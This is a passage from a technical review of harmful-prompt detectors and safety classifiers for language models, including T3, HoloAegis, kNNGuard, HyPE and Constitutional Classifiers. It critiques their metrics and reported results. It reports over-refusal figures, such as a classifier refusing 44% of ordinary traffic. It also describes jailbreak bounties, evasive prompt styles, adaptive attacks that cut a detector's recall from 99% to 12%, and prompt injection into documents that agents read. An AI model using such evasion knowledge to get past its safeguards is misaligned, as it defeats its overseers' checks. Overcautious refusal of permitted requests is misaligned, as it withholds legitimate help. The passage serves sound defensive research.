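Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but their reported figures appear to be shares of harmful prompts. One test used 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, and its reported rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600. No whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage. Another test used 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, and its rate of 4.35% is 2 out of 46.

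The figures therefore probably give the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it lets 95% of safe prompts pass, a common convention in OOD research. If so, Llama Guard misses 82% of the toxic comments in Civil Comments at that setting, and the paper's claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives means up to 40 times fewer misses.

The table uses this reading for the one-class SVM version of T3. The last column gives the highest AUROC among the guard models and commercial moderation services in the comparison.

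| Benchmark | T3's AUROC | Harmful texts missed at 5% false positives | Best AUROC among other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2% | 0.92 |
| Civil Comments | 0.97 | 17% | 0.97 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.97 | 17% | 0.94 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 0.89 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68% | 0.88 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | 0.85 |
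| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | 0.84 |

The first three benchmarks contain toxic posts, comments and other web text. T3 does very well on them, though its lead is smaller than the paper claims. The paper compares T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for "the best baseline", but it also reports 51.7% for Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service. On Civil Comments, Perspective API missed 14% of toxic comments and T3 missed 17%.

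T3 is much weaker on the other six benchmarks, except AdvBench. These six consist mainly of requests to a chatbot, as do the safe texts in T3's reference set. Guard models and moderation services rank the texts better than T3 on four of the six, even though some guard models return only labels, which lowers their AUROC.

The way the researchers formed test batches may also have helped T3. If a batch contains many similar harmful texts, the balls around them will be small, which lowers their recall and coverage. In a separate test, T3 missed 21% to 35% of harmful texts when it used only precision and density, but at most 4% when it used only recall and coverage, the two statistics that depend on the batch. AdvBench's requests closely resemble one another, which might partly explain T3's good result on that benchmark.

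In a deployed system, the other texts in a batch would come from unrelated users. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program that serves language models, where it checked replies in batches of 32 as the model generated them. This added only 1.5% to 6% to the running time. But the paper's theorem gives safe text an expected recall of $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of test texts. The researchers fitted this version to 1,000 safe instructions split into halves of 500, so safe replies in a batch of 32 would have about 16 times the recall seen in training. Unless the software corrects for batch size, T3 could score these safe replies as unusual. The published results for this version include its speed but not its accuracy.

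T3's performance may also depend heavily on the encoders it uses. With an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the one-class SVM version missed 40% of OffensEval's harmful texts instead of 2%. Ganguly and colleagues emphasise that T3 still beat other OOD methods with the same embeddings, but an operator could not assume that a larger encoder would improve T3.

### Harmful and safe text from different sources

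In most of these tests, the harmful texts come from the benchmark, while the safe ones come from a held-out part of the instruction collections used to fit the detector. A detector can therefore separate the two groups by topic, style, length or language without using any information about harm. Fomin found the same problem in probes trained on datasets that were each entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

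Civil Comments would allow a better test because its comments are rated for toxicity, so T3 could also be run on the harmless ones. If it flagged most of those too, it would be detecting online comments rather than toxicity.

An experiment by Ganguly and colleagues shows that a change of topic is enough for a detector to flag a text as unfamiliar. They used mathematics problems as the reference texts and tested several detectors on philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly all the detectors separated these topics from mathematics almost perfectly. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on its subject, but it means a detector can flag a harmless recipe.

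The specialised tests have the same weakness. T3 had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on harmful prompts about programming, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media. The researchers conclude that harmful content in these areas has a consistent geometric signature. But the safe texts were general instructions, so the tests leave out harmless questions such as those about pay and holidays that a human resources chatbot would routinely receive.

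T3's AUROC was also about 0.98 on harmful prompts in each of more than a dozen languages. It was just as high in English, so the difference in language can't be the only explanation for the high scores. However, the test included no harmless text in those languages, so we can't tell from it whether the detector would raise false alarms on text like the harmless Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues use.

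The WildGuardMix benchmark does label harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of that test from the usual instruction collections. They also counted adversarial prompts as harmful, even those labelled harmless. T3 therefore got credit for flagging some harmless prompts in its AUROC of 0.89 on the human-labelled part.

The safe reference set may not be entirely safe either. The main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as the set's sources. An appendix adds HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot responses that the paper elsewhere describes as containing extensive toxic content, including lists of profanities.

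### Tests with closer comparisons

Four tests allow a closer look at difficult cases. The ranges cover the two versions of T3.

| Test | Safe texts | Harmful texts | T3's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | General instructions | XSTest questions | 0.58–0.68 |
| HH-RLHF | Preferred chatbot responses | Rejected responses | About 0.5 |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Toxic prompts | 0.91–0.93 |
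| HILL | Dolly instructions | Harmful requests disguised as educational questions | 0.98 |

Only two of them, HH-RLHF and OR-Bench, take their safe and harmful texts from the same collection. HH-RLHF is a near-OOD test, because the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word and typically have a cosine similarity above 0.95. No method in the comparison did significantly better than guessing on it. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic content in the supposedly safe responses. Another likely cause is that the labels record which of two responses people preferred. A rejected response may be less helpful rather than harmful, so even a perfect harm classifier could do badly.

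The OR-Bench result is better evidence for T3, but it comes from a version fitted to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, including many that sound dangerous. The test therefore does not show how often the general version of T3 flags such questions. If the published rates are shares of missed toxic prompts, the test also does not establish the paper's claim of 75% fewer unnecessary refusals. An operator could similarly fit T3 to messages that its own classifier had wrongly flagged, which would probably be worthwhile.

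On OR-Bench, T3 missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 model missed 15%. But Llama Guard had the lower AUROC, 0.89, so which is better depends on how many false positives the operator accepts.

On HILL, T3 appears to detect harmful requests written to look innocent. It missed only 2 of the 46, though with so few prompts the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that T3 detects these requests because they express harmful intent in atypical ways. A simpler possibility is that the requests share a style absent from Dolly's instructions. Testing T3 on harmless educational questions in the same style would distinguish the two explanations.

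XSTest's questions, by contrast, are short and plainly worded, so they resemble the instructions in T3's reference set. T3 could barely tell the safe texts from the harmful ones, even though the two came from different sources.

An appendix reports results for two simpler scores, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance. On XSTest, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.23, so it rated a harmful question as more typical than a safe instruction 77% of the time. Its AUROC was also below 0.3 on AdvBench, BeaverTails and MaliciousInstruct, and nearest-neighbour distance scored below 0.5 on all four datasets. Harmful requests may lie near the centre of the reference texts because they are short and simple, while the safe collections also contain long and unusual instructions. Reversing the score would make the detector flag the most ordinary requests, so it would not be a sensible fix.

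### Why unfamiliarity cannot replace a judgement of harm

Better density estimates would not remove two limits of this approach. Unfamiliar text may be harmless, and harmful text may look familiar. Write $s(x)$ for the density of acceptable texts at an embedding $x$, $h(x)$ for the density of harmful ones, and $\pi$ for the share of all messages that are harmful. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, h(x)}{\pi\, h(x) + (1 - \pi)\, s(x)}$$

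A detector fitted only to acceptable text estimates $s(x)$ and has no information about $h(x)$. Suppose a service receives a million messages, and two kinds of message occupy small regions of equal size in the embedding space.

| Kind of message | Acceptable | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather questions in Swahili | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Questions about household chemicals | 9,000 | 3,000 | 25% |

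Acceptable messages are 90 times denser in the second region, so the detector treats questions about chemicals as far more familiar. As its threshold becomes stricter, it flags the harmless weather questions first. It would make this mistake even if it used the exact value of $s(x)$.

Harmful text can also cluster in particular parts of the region that familiar text occupies. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fitted detectors to the activations that safe texts produce in six language models, and found that unsafe texts fell mostly into a few of the clusters formed by the safe ones.

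Mahalanobis distance gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91 on the six models. Chen and colleagues' main alternative encodes activations with a sparse autoencoder and finds the nearest cluster of safe texts. It then measures the distance to that cluster's centre, using only features that are often active on safe text. The best AUROC for any of their new methods was 0.94, on Llama 3 8B. A linear probe trained with unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99.

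The probe's advantage might shrink on kinds of harm missing from its training data, and those are the cases these detectors are meant for. But Chen and colleagues also report near-optimal performance after adjusting the scores with a labelled sample of about 1% of the data. Unsafe texts tend to fall in certain clusters, so even a few labels can show where a familiar-looking input deserves more suspicion.

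### Comparing an input with both kinds of example

Some systems keep reference examples of both acceptable and harmful text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, group the embeddings of each kind into up to 300 clusters and store the cluster centres, which they call anchors. For an input $q$ and a set of anchors $A$, they compute

$$U(q; A) = -\tau \ln\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{a \in N_k(q, A)} e^{(q \cdot a - 1)/\tau} \right)$$

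Here $N_k(q, A)$ contains the $k$ anchors most similar to the input, and $q \cdot a$ is the cosine similarity. With $\tau = 0.05$, the closest anchors count most. The final score is $U$ for the unsafe anchors minus $U$ for the safe ones, so a low score suggests that the input is harmful.

Suppose the nearest unsafe anchors all have a similarity of 0.8 to the input and the nearest safe ones 0.7. The two values of $U$ are then 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is their difference, $-0.1$. If the similarities are instead 0.12 and 0.10, the score is $-0.02$. At a threshold of 0, the system treats both inputs as harmful, although the second is far from every anchor. The subtraction discards how far the input is from the anchors, so this method is a classifier rather than an OOD detector.

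The results show where distances between embeddings are enough to identify harm. The guard models WildGuard and ShieldGemma have 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, respectively.

| Benchmark | HoloAegis AUROC | WildGuard AUROC | ShieldGemma AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| XSTest | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

HoloAegis's anchors come from labelled examples in each benchmark's training data, which the guard models were not given. HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so the ones used in the test must have come from elsewhere, and differences between the sources may explain part of the 0.99. These figures come from a September 2026 revision in which Li and colleagues replaced some earlier results that had no traceable experimental records.

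XSTest is the more informative case because HoloAegis did little better than guessing on it, even with labelled XSTest examples, while WildGuard separated safe from unsafe questions almost perfectly. The text therefore contains the information needed to judge these questions, but the distances between the encoder's embeddings reflect little of it. For example, a question about killing a person and one about killing a computer process can have similar embeddings because they share most of their wording.

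Li and colleagues sent the cases HoloAegis was uncertain about to WildGuard, a guard model. On XSTest, this raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.94 but required sending WildGuard 96% of the questions. On HarmBench, the same procedure lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.84, because WildGuard was worse than HoloAegis on the cases it received. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the better system for each area of use in advance instead of relying on the confidence of individual scores.

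Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) uses only 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable prompts. Mindgard, an AI security company, developed it with Lancaster University. The system compares a prompt's activations with the stored examples at several layers of a language model. At each layer, the nearest examples vote, with weights inversely proportional to their distance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}$$

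The label $y_i$ is 1 for an unacceptable example and 0 for an acceptable one. Tripling every distance $d_i$ leaves the score unchanged, so the vote does not measure unfamiliarity either. The system combines the votes across layers, then combines the result with a similar vote based on sentence embeddings.

Mindgard reports an average F1 score of 87.4% across six areas, including 99.1% for programming requests, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts. If all six areas count equally, the other three (general safety, evasive prompts and prompt injection) average only about 77%. The first three tests measure whether the system can tell if a text belongs to the service's subject, which is much easier to judge with a distance score than whether a fluent request is harmful. An operator can update the system in seconds by changing the stored examples.

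Length alone can make a prompt look different from the stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested kNNGuard on prompts longer than its stored examples, which had at most 256 tokens. Averaged over two language models, the AUROC of the activation votes for harmful content fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

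The sentence-embedding votes degraded less on the long prompts, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.76, because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens. This truncation worked because the harmful content ran through the whole prompt. It would not help if the only harmful sentence came at the end.

Ronchetti improved the activation votes by adding a separate set of longer examples, which raised their AUROC on long prompts to 0.72. Scoring the prompt every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.83. Neither change required training. The problem was partly that the reference set did not match the inputs, much as it was for T3.

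### A detector with one learned number

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, test a detector for image-generation prompts on closely matched text. Their encoder places prompts in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits data arranged like a branching tree. The detector, HyPE, flags a prompt if its distance from a fixed centre exceeds a radius $R$. Training on $n$ harmless prompts at distances $d_i$ chooses the radius that minimises

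$$\frac{1}{2} R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, d_i - R)$$

The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. At the minimum, the share of training prompts outside the radius is about $\nu R$, so a larger $\nu$ makes the detector stricter. The researchers set $\nu$ to 0.0325.

HyPE learns only this one number from harmless prompts, but its encoder had already been trained on pairs of safe and unsafe images and texts, so its knowledge of harm comes from the encoder. When the researchers replaced that encoder with CLIP, an ordinary image-and-text encoder, and used a similar detector in ordinary space, recall was 96% and the F1 score was 0.66, which implies that the detector also flagged nearly all the harmless prompts. This comparison changes both the geometry and the encoder's safety training, so it does not show how much the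 hyperbolic space contributes.

Each harmful prompt in the following tests has a harmless counterpart with similar wording. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Pairs | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 5,000 | 98% | 2% |
| MMA | 905 | 92% | 2% |
| SneakyPrompt | 182 | 93% | 44% |

The first two results are impressive because topic and style can't explain them. But HyPE was trained on harmless prompts from ViSU, so the ViSU test is close to its training data. In SneakyPrompt, many of the harmless counterparts may still be suggestive, since one printed example describes a woman in lingerie dancing with a man. HyPE caught only 66% of the harmful prompts in I2P*, a set of more mildly worded prompts, such as a request for a photo of a politician with a gun at a protest.

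Attackers have defeated such detectors by adapting their prompts to evade them. In Maljkovic and colleagues' own test, HyPE's recall fell from 99% to 12%, although the prompts that evaded detection had often lost much of their harmful meaning.

### Using the score to find new training examples

A detector can also supply a guard model with new prompts to learn from, even if it isn't used to block them. The guard model in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to find unfamiliar prompts and then learns from them. The detector flagged at least 992 of the 1,050 OOD prompts in a test set, and the researchers used the flagged prompts to simulate gradual updates.

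All 992 prompts were attempts to get past a chatbot's safety training, so the simulation could treat every flagged prompt as an example of harm. In real use, some flagged prompts would be harmless messages in a new language or on a new subject. Someone would have to label the flagged prompts before training, or the update would teach the guard model to block the harmless ones.

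## What broader training data and adversarial training change

Training on new examples changes the classifier's predictions, whereas adding an out-of-distribution detector does not. How far the change extends to other inputs depends on where the new examples' embeddings lie.

### What a new example changes

The earlier linear head has weights $(3, 0, -0.8)$ and a bias of 0, and its training embeddings all had a third coordinate of 0. If Swahili sentences have a third coordinate of 5, the head wrongly accepts a harmful Swahili request at $(1, 0, 5)$. If developers add such requests to the training data, along with harmless ones at $(-1, 0, 5)$, the loss on the harmful requests moves the third weight from $-0.8$ towards 0. The head then scores Swahili requests much as it scores English ones.

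The new examples need to include both harmful and harmless requests. If developers add only the harmful ones, training keeps raising the third weight, because a higher weight lowers the loss. Once that weight passes 0.6, the head also flags the harmless Swahili requests.

The Swahili texts extend the training data over more of the natural-text manifold, but no number of them can change the classifier's weights in directions that natural text never uses. Only unnatural inputs can constrain those weights, and each one adds at most one new direction. With 1,000 unused directions, plain gradient descent needs at least 1,000 unnatural inputs before it can adjust a linear head's weights in all of them. A classifier with a curved boundary may need far more.

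### The covering argument

Suppose a classifier could judge a text only if a training example lay close to it. Developers would then have to spread examples over the whole region. On a line of length 1, a spacing of 0.1 takes 10 examples. A square takes 100, and a unit cube of $k$ dimensions with spacing $s$ takes

$$N = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{k}$$

| Intrinsic dimension | Examples needed at spacing 0.1 | Increase in data needed to halve the spacing |
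|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 times |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | About 1 million times |

If Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples were spread evenly over a unit cube, they would be about 0.25 apart in 10 dimensions and 0.5 apart in 20. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's estimates for text embeddings ranged from 11 to 81 dimensions, so no realistic dataset could cover natural text densely.

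Classifiers do much better than this because the right verdict does not change arbitrarily from one cell of the cube to the next. If harm depends on only one of the ten directions, ten examples along that direction locate the boundary to within 0.1. Even a flat boundary at an unknown angle has only 11 adjustable numbers, ten weights and a bias. Pretraining can supply useful directions before safety training. A language model trained on a lot of French and English may give a request similar embeddings in both languages, so the safety examples only need to show which directions indicate harm. This would explain why 500 labelled examples were enough for Ermellino and colleagues' probes on a known kind of text.

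This benefit lasts only as long as the learned direction tracks harm. When Fomin left the Enron emails out of training, for example, adding more prompts from the remaining datasets would probably not have reduced the false positives much, but adding harmless emails from another company might have. The next section describes an experiment in which Feng and colleagues directly tested the value of more diverse data.

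### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses training data designed for variety. The data is based on a constitution, which lists the kinds of content the classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. In a version about chemical weapons, the classifier should block content about purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes queries about both kinds of content, along with harmful and harmless replies.

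The developers then augment the data by making altered copies that keep the original label. They translate texts, reword them and apply known evasion techniques, sometimes several at once. They also add harmless queries from contractors and attacks generated by another language model.

Each altered copy of a training example keeps its label but falls in a different part of the embedding space. The list of allowed content adds harmless examples on the same topics as the harmful ones, so the topic alone can't predict the label. Sharma and colleagues call this list essential for limiting false positives.

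They tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded, although some obtained part of the information. However, this version was far too strict for practical use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

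A later version was much more practical. With classifiers trained on the chemical-weapons rules, the model refused over 95% of held-out evasive prompts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 5,681 held-out prompts used alterations that were absent from the training data, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers generalise to new forms. It doesn't show that they generalise to new subjects, because all the prompts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The narrow subject also makes the task easier, since the training examples need to cover only a small part of the natural-text manifold. The researchers tuned their thresholds on the same dataset that the held-out prompts came from,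 which may have raised the figure a little.

Performance generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of alteration. The last result is the most relevant to coverage. The researchers ran that experiment with a quarter of the usual training data, so variety itself seems to help.

Synthetic data can introduce its own shortcut, the writing style of the model that generated it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of safety classifiers, found signs of this in its test data. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts, and a small Mistral model used as a classifier caught a suspiciously high 97% of all the harmful prompts. After another model reworded the synthetic prompts, the Mistral classifier caught 94%, while the other classifiers' results hardly changed. Constitutional Classifiers could have a similar problem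 because the contractors' queries are all harmless, though the synthetic harmless examples should reduce the risk.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cost column shows each system's cost as a percentage of the first system's. The vulnerability column shows the number of attacks that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

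| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

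The last system saves a lot of compute because its probe uses almost none and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The gain in robustness is less certain because the rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities. If the last system were no better than the first, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in its 198,000 test queries about 12% of the time.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third system either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

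These results provide little evidence about the value of broader data. The second system reuses the earlier request classifier without any special training, so it probably improved because it could read the request and the reply together. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available examples also did not improve it. A linear probe can gain little from more examples of the same kind, whereas the fine-tuned classifiers of 2025 kept improving with more data.

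Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and a separate classifier on data from the same distribution, yet the probe's and classifier's scores on evasive prompts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's caught more of these prompts than either did alone. Some blind spots therefore seem to depend on the network that produces the embedding, and changing the training examples is not the only way to reduce them.

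### Training on deliberately strange examples

Most of these altered texts still mean something. Developers can also add inputs that are strange on purpose, a method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named outlier exposure in 2018. The classifier learns to be uncertain about the outliers through an extra term in the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p_j)\right]$$

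Here $p_j$ is the predicted probability of harm for outlier $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the $m$ outliers. Each outlier's term is smallest at $p_j = 0.5$, so unusual inputs should be identifiable by their scores near 0.5.

A linear head can't make full use of this method. Suppose the ordinary harmful texts lie at $(1, 0, 0)$ and the acceptable ones at $(-1, 0, 0)$, in equal numbers, and the outliers lie at $(\pm 1, 0, \pm 5)$. With $\lambda = 1$, training usefully removes the leftover third weight, but the head must then give the outliers the same scores as the ordinary texts beside them. The best compromise is a first weight of about 1.1, which makes the head less certain about ordinary texts as well as outliers. It assigns a 0.75 probability of harm to the ordinary harmful texts and to half of the outliers.

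A network with a hidden layer can do better because it can pull the score towards 0 as the third coordinate moves away from 0 in either direction. Even then, training on outliers constrains the score only where the outliers lie and wherever else the network generalises from them. For example, training on random strings probably has little effect on how a classifier scores Swahili. If the outliers include unfamiliar natural text, the classifier may also become uncertain about harmless messages that it could have learned to accept.

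### Perturbed embeddings and paraphrased text

Adversarial training uses correctly labeled examples that are hard for the current classifier or that imitate an evader's changes. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares two ways of making such examples. The paper's classifier protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. It checks the documents an agent reads for hidden malicious instructions and removes any sentence it flags.

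A frozen encoder turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers. Another 1,024 numbers record how the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is present. A small network with two hidden layers classifies the combined vector. Adversarial training then minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{orig}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the adversarial examples.

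The first method perturbs the vector of a malicious sentence directly. It looks for the change that most increases the loss while moving no coordinate by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. For a linear head, the lowest score that such a change can produce is

$$z_{\text{worst}} = z - \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

With the weights $(3, 0, -0.8)$, a harmful text at $(1, 0, 0)$ scores 3, but shifting each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can lower the score to $3 - 0.5 \times 3.8 = 1.1$. Reducing the third weight to 0 raises this worst-case score to 1.5, so adversarial training shrinks leftover weights that ordinary training never changes. It can constrain the normal directions without training on any unnatural text.

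However, the perturbed vectors may not correspond to any text. Both halves of Liu and colleagues' vector depend on the same sentence, and there may be no sentence that changes both in the required way. Training may then use part of the classifier's capacity on inputs nobody can send. The method also enlarges the region the classifier treats as malicious, which may then include harmless sentences.

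The second method uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious instructions, with up to three versions in each of seven styles. The encoder then embeds the paraphrases, so every training vector comes from real text. But the paraphrases cover only seven styles, and the language model writes them without information about the classifier's weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods against an automated attacker that adapts to the defence. The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

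| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Classifier, ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Perturbed embeddings, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
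| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The two methods give similar results, and Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbing embeddings is useful even if no text produces the perturbed vectors. On AgentDyn, few attacks succeed with either method at $\alpha = 0.05$, but the agent also completes almost none of its tasks, probably because the classifier removes so many harmless sentences.

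Lowering the classifier's threshold would also stop more attacks and reduce the number of tasks completed, so it is a useful comparison. When the researchers lowered the ordinary classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, 6.9% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded and the agent completed 18.3% of its tasks. With adversarial training at $\alpha = 0.01$, about the same share of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed about 25% of its tasks. This suggests that adversarial training improved the classifier's boundary as well as making it stricter.

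The evidence for that improvement is weak because the task results are noisy. Raising the threshold to 0.75 should help the agent, because the classifier removes fewer sentences, but the completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The 36.7% may therefore be high by chance. If so, the table exaggerates how much the milder adversarial training hurts the agent.

The loss in task completion also varies by subject. Adversarial training greatly reduced successful attacks on banking tasks with almost no such loss, but on GitHub tasks it caused a large drop in task completion and only a small gain in security. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ separately for each use.

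### Retraining on unfamiliar traffic

Developers can't generate training examples of a threat they haven't thought of, but they can add them after it appears. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds such examples for a commercial guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. The security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026.

To find new kinds of harmful content, the system computes each conversation's average cosine distance from its ten nearest training examples and keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data. If at least 30 of these form a cluster, Sangfor's security team decides whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. The team collects new evasion techniques by hand from customers' reports, its own tests and published research.

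Once the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples cover the same topic, so the guard model can't rely on the topic alone. The current guard model then classifies the new examples. The system keeps every example that the model classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and some of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard model on the old and new data, starting from the original language model.

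Ming and colleagues report the guard model's F1 score on six threats, in the order in which they added them.

| Threat | Original model | Just before training on the threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evasive style | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
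| Second evasive style | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third evasive style | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on one threat helped only a little with the others. Five rounds of new data raised the score on the third evasive style by about 11 points, and the round targeting that style then raised it by 28. We would expect this if new examples mainly extend the training region around them. The gains carried over to separate collections of the same evasive styles, where the final model scored between 92 and 97. On six general benchmarks, its scores stayed within a point of the original model's or improved.

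The new data also reduced false positives. The original model caught 97% of harmful prompts in the second evasive style but flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After training on harmful and harmless examples in that style, it caught 98% and flagged 2%.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice a threat and gather 30 examples of it, which may be much longer. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language that the models writing the training data handle poorly, so the system could not produce the good examples the guard model needed.

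These are the developers' own results, and they don't show how many of the 15 threats the distance score found. Ming and colleagues note that new kinds of harm are discovered mainly through customers. They also tested AdaptiveGuard, whose detector missed both kinds of misinformation because they looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to block them.

### General models as safety classifiers

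Broad pretraining might let a model judge unfamiliar text without any safety examples at all. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this with a benchmark called BELLS. They simply asked general-purpose language models whether each prompt was harmful and compared the answers with the verdicts of five specialised products. The BELLS score is

$$S = 0.25\, D_{\text{plain}} + 0.25\, D_{\text{evasive}} + 0.5\,(1 - F)$$

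where the two $D$ terms are the shares of plainly worded and evasive harmful prompts caught, and $F$ is the false positive rate on plain harmless prompts. A system that accepts everything scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, and it was itself an older general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

One product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the evasive harmful prompts but only 0.2% of the plain ones. (The published summary appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by its breakdown of plain prompts.) The team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that most of the products flagged any question in a familiar evasive template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They seem to have learned to detect the form of an attack rather than harmful content. But some of them, including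 LLM Guard, were designed to detect attacks, which partly explains why they missed plain harmful requests.

The tests date from January and February 2025, and specialised classifiers have since caught up with general models on plain requests. In BELLS-O, which covers 33 systems, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% of harmful requests and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. The difference in detection was not statistically significant. The specialised systems were typically about five times as fast as the general models.

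General models kept their advantage on evasive prompts. The median general model flagged 14.2% of harmless requests in evasive form, compared with 50.4% for the median specialised detector. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. General models did worse on prompt injection, where the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% and no general model caught more than 69.2%. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models to look for harm rather than injected instructions, which may explain part of that gap.

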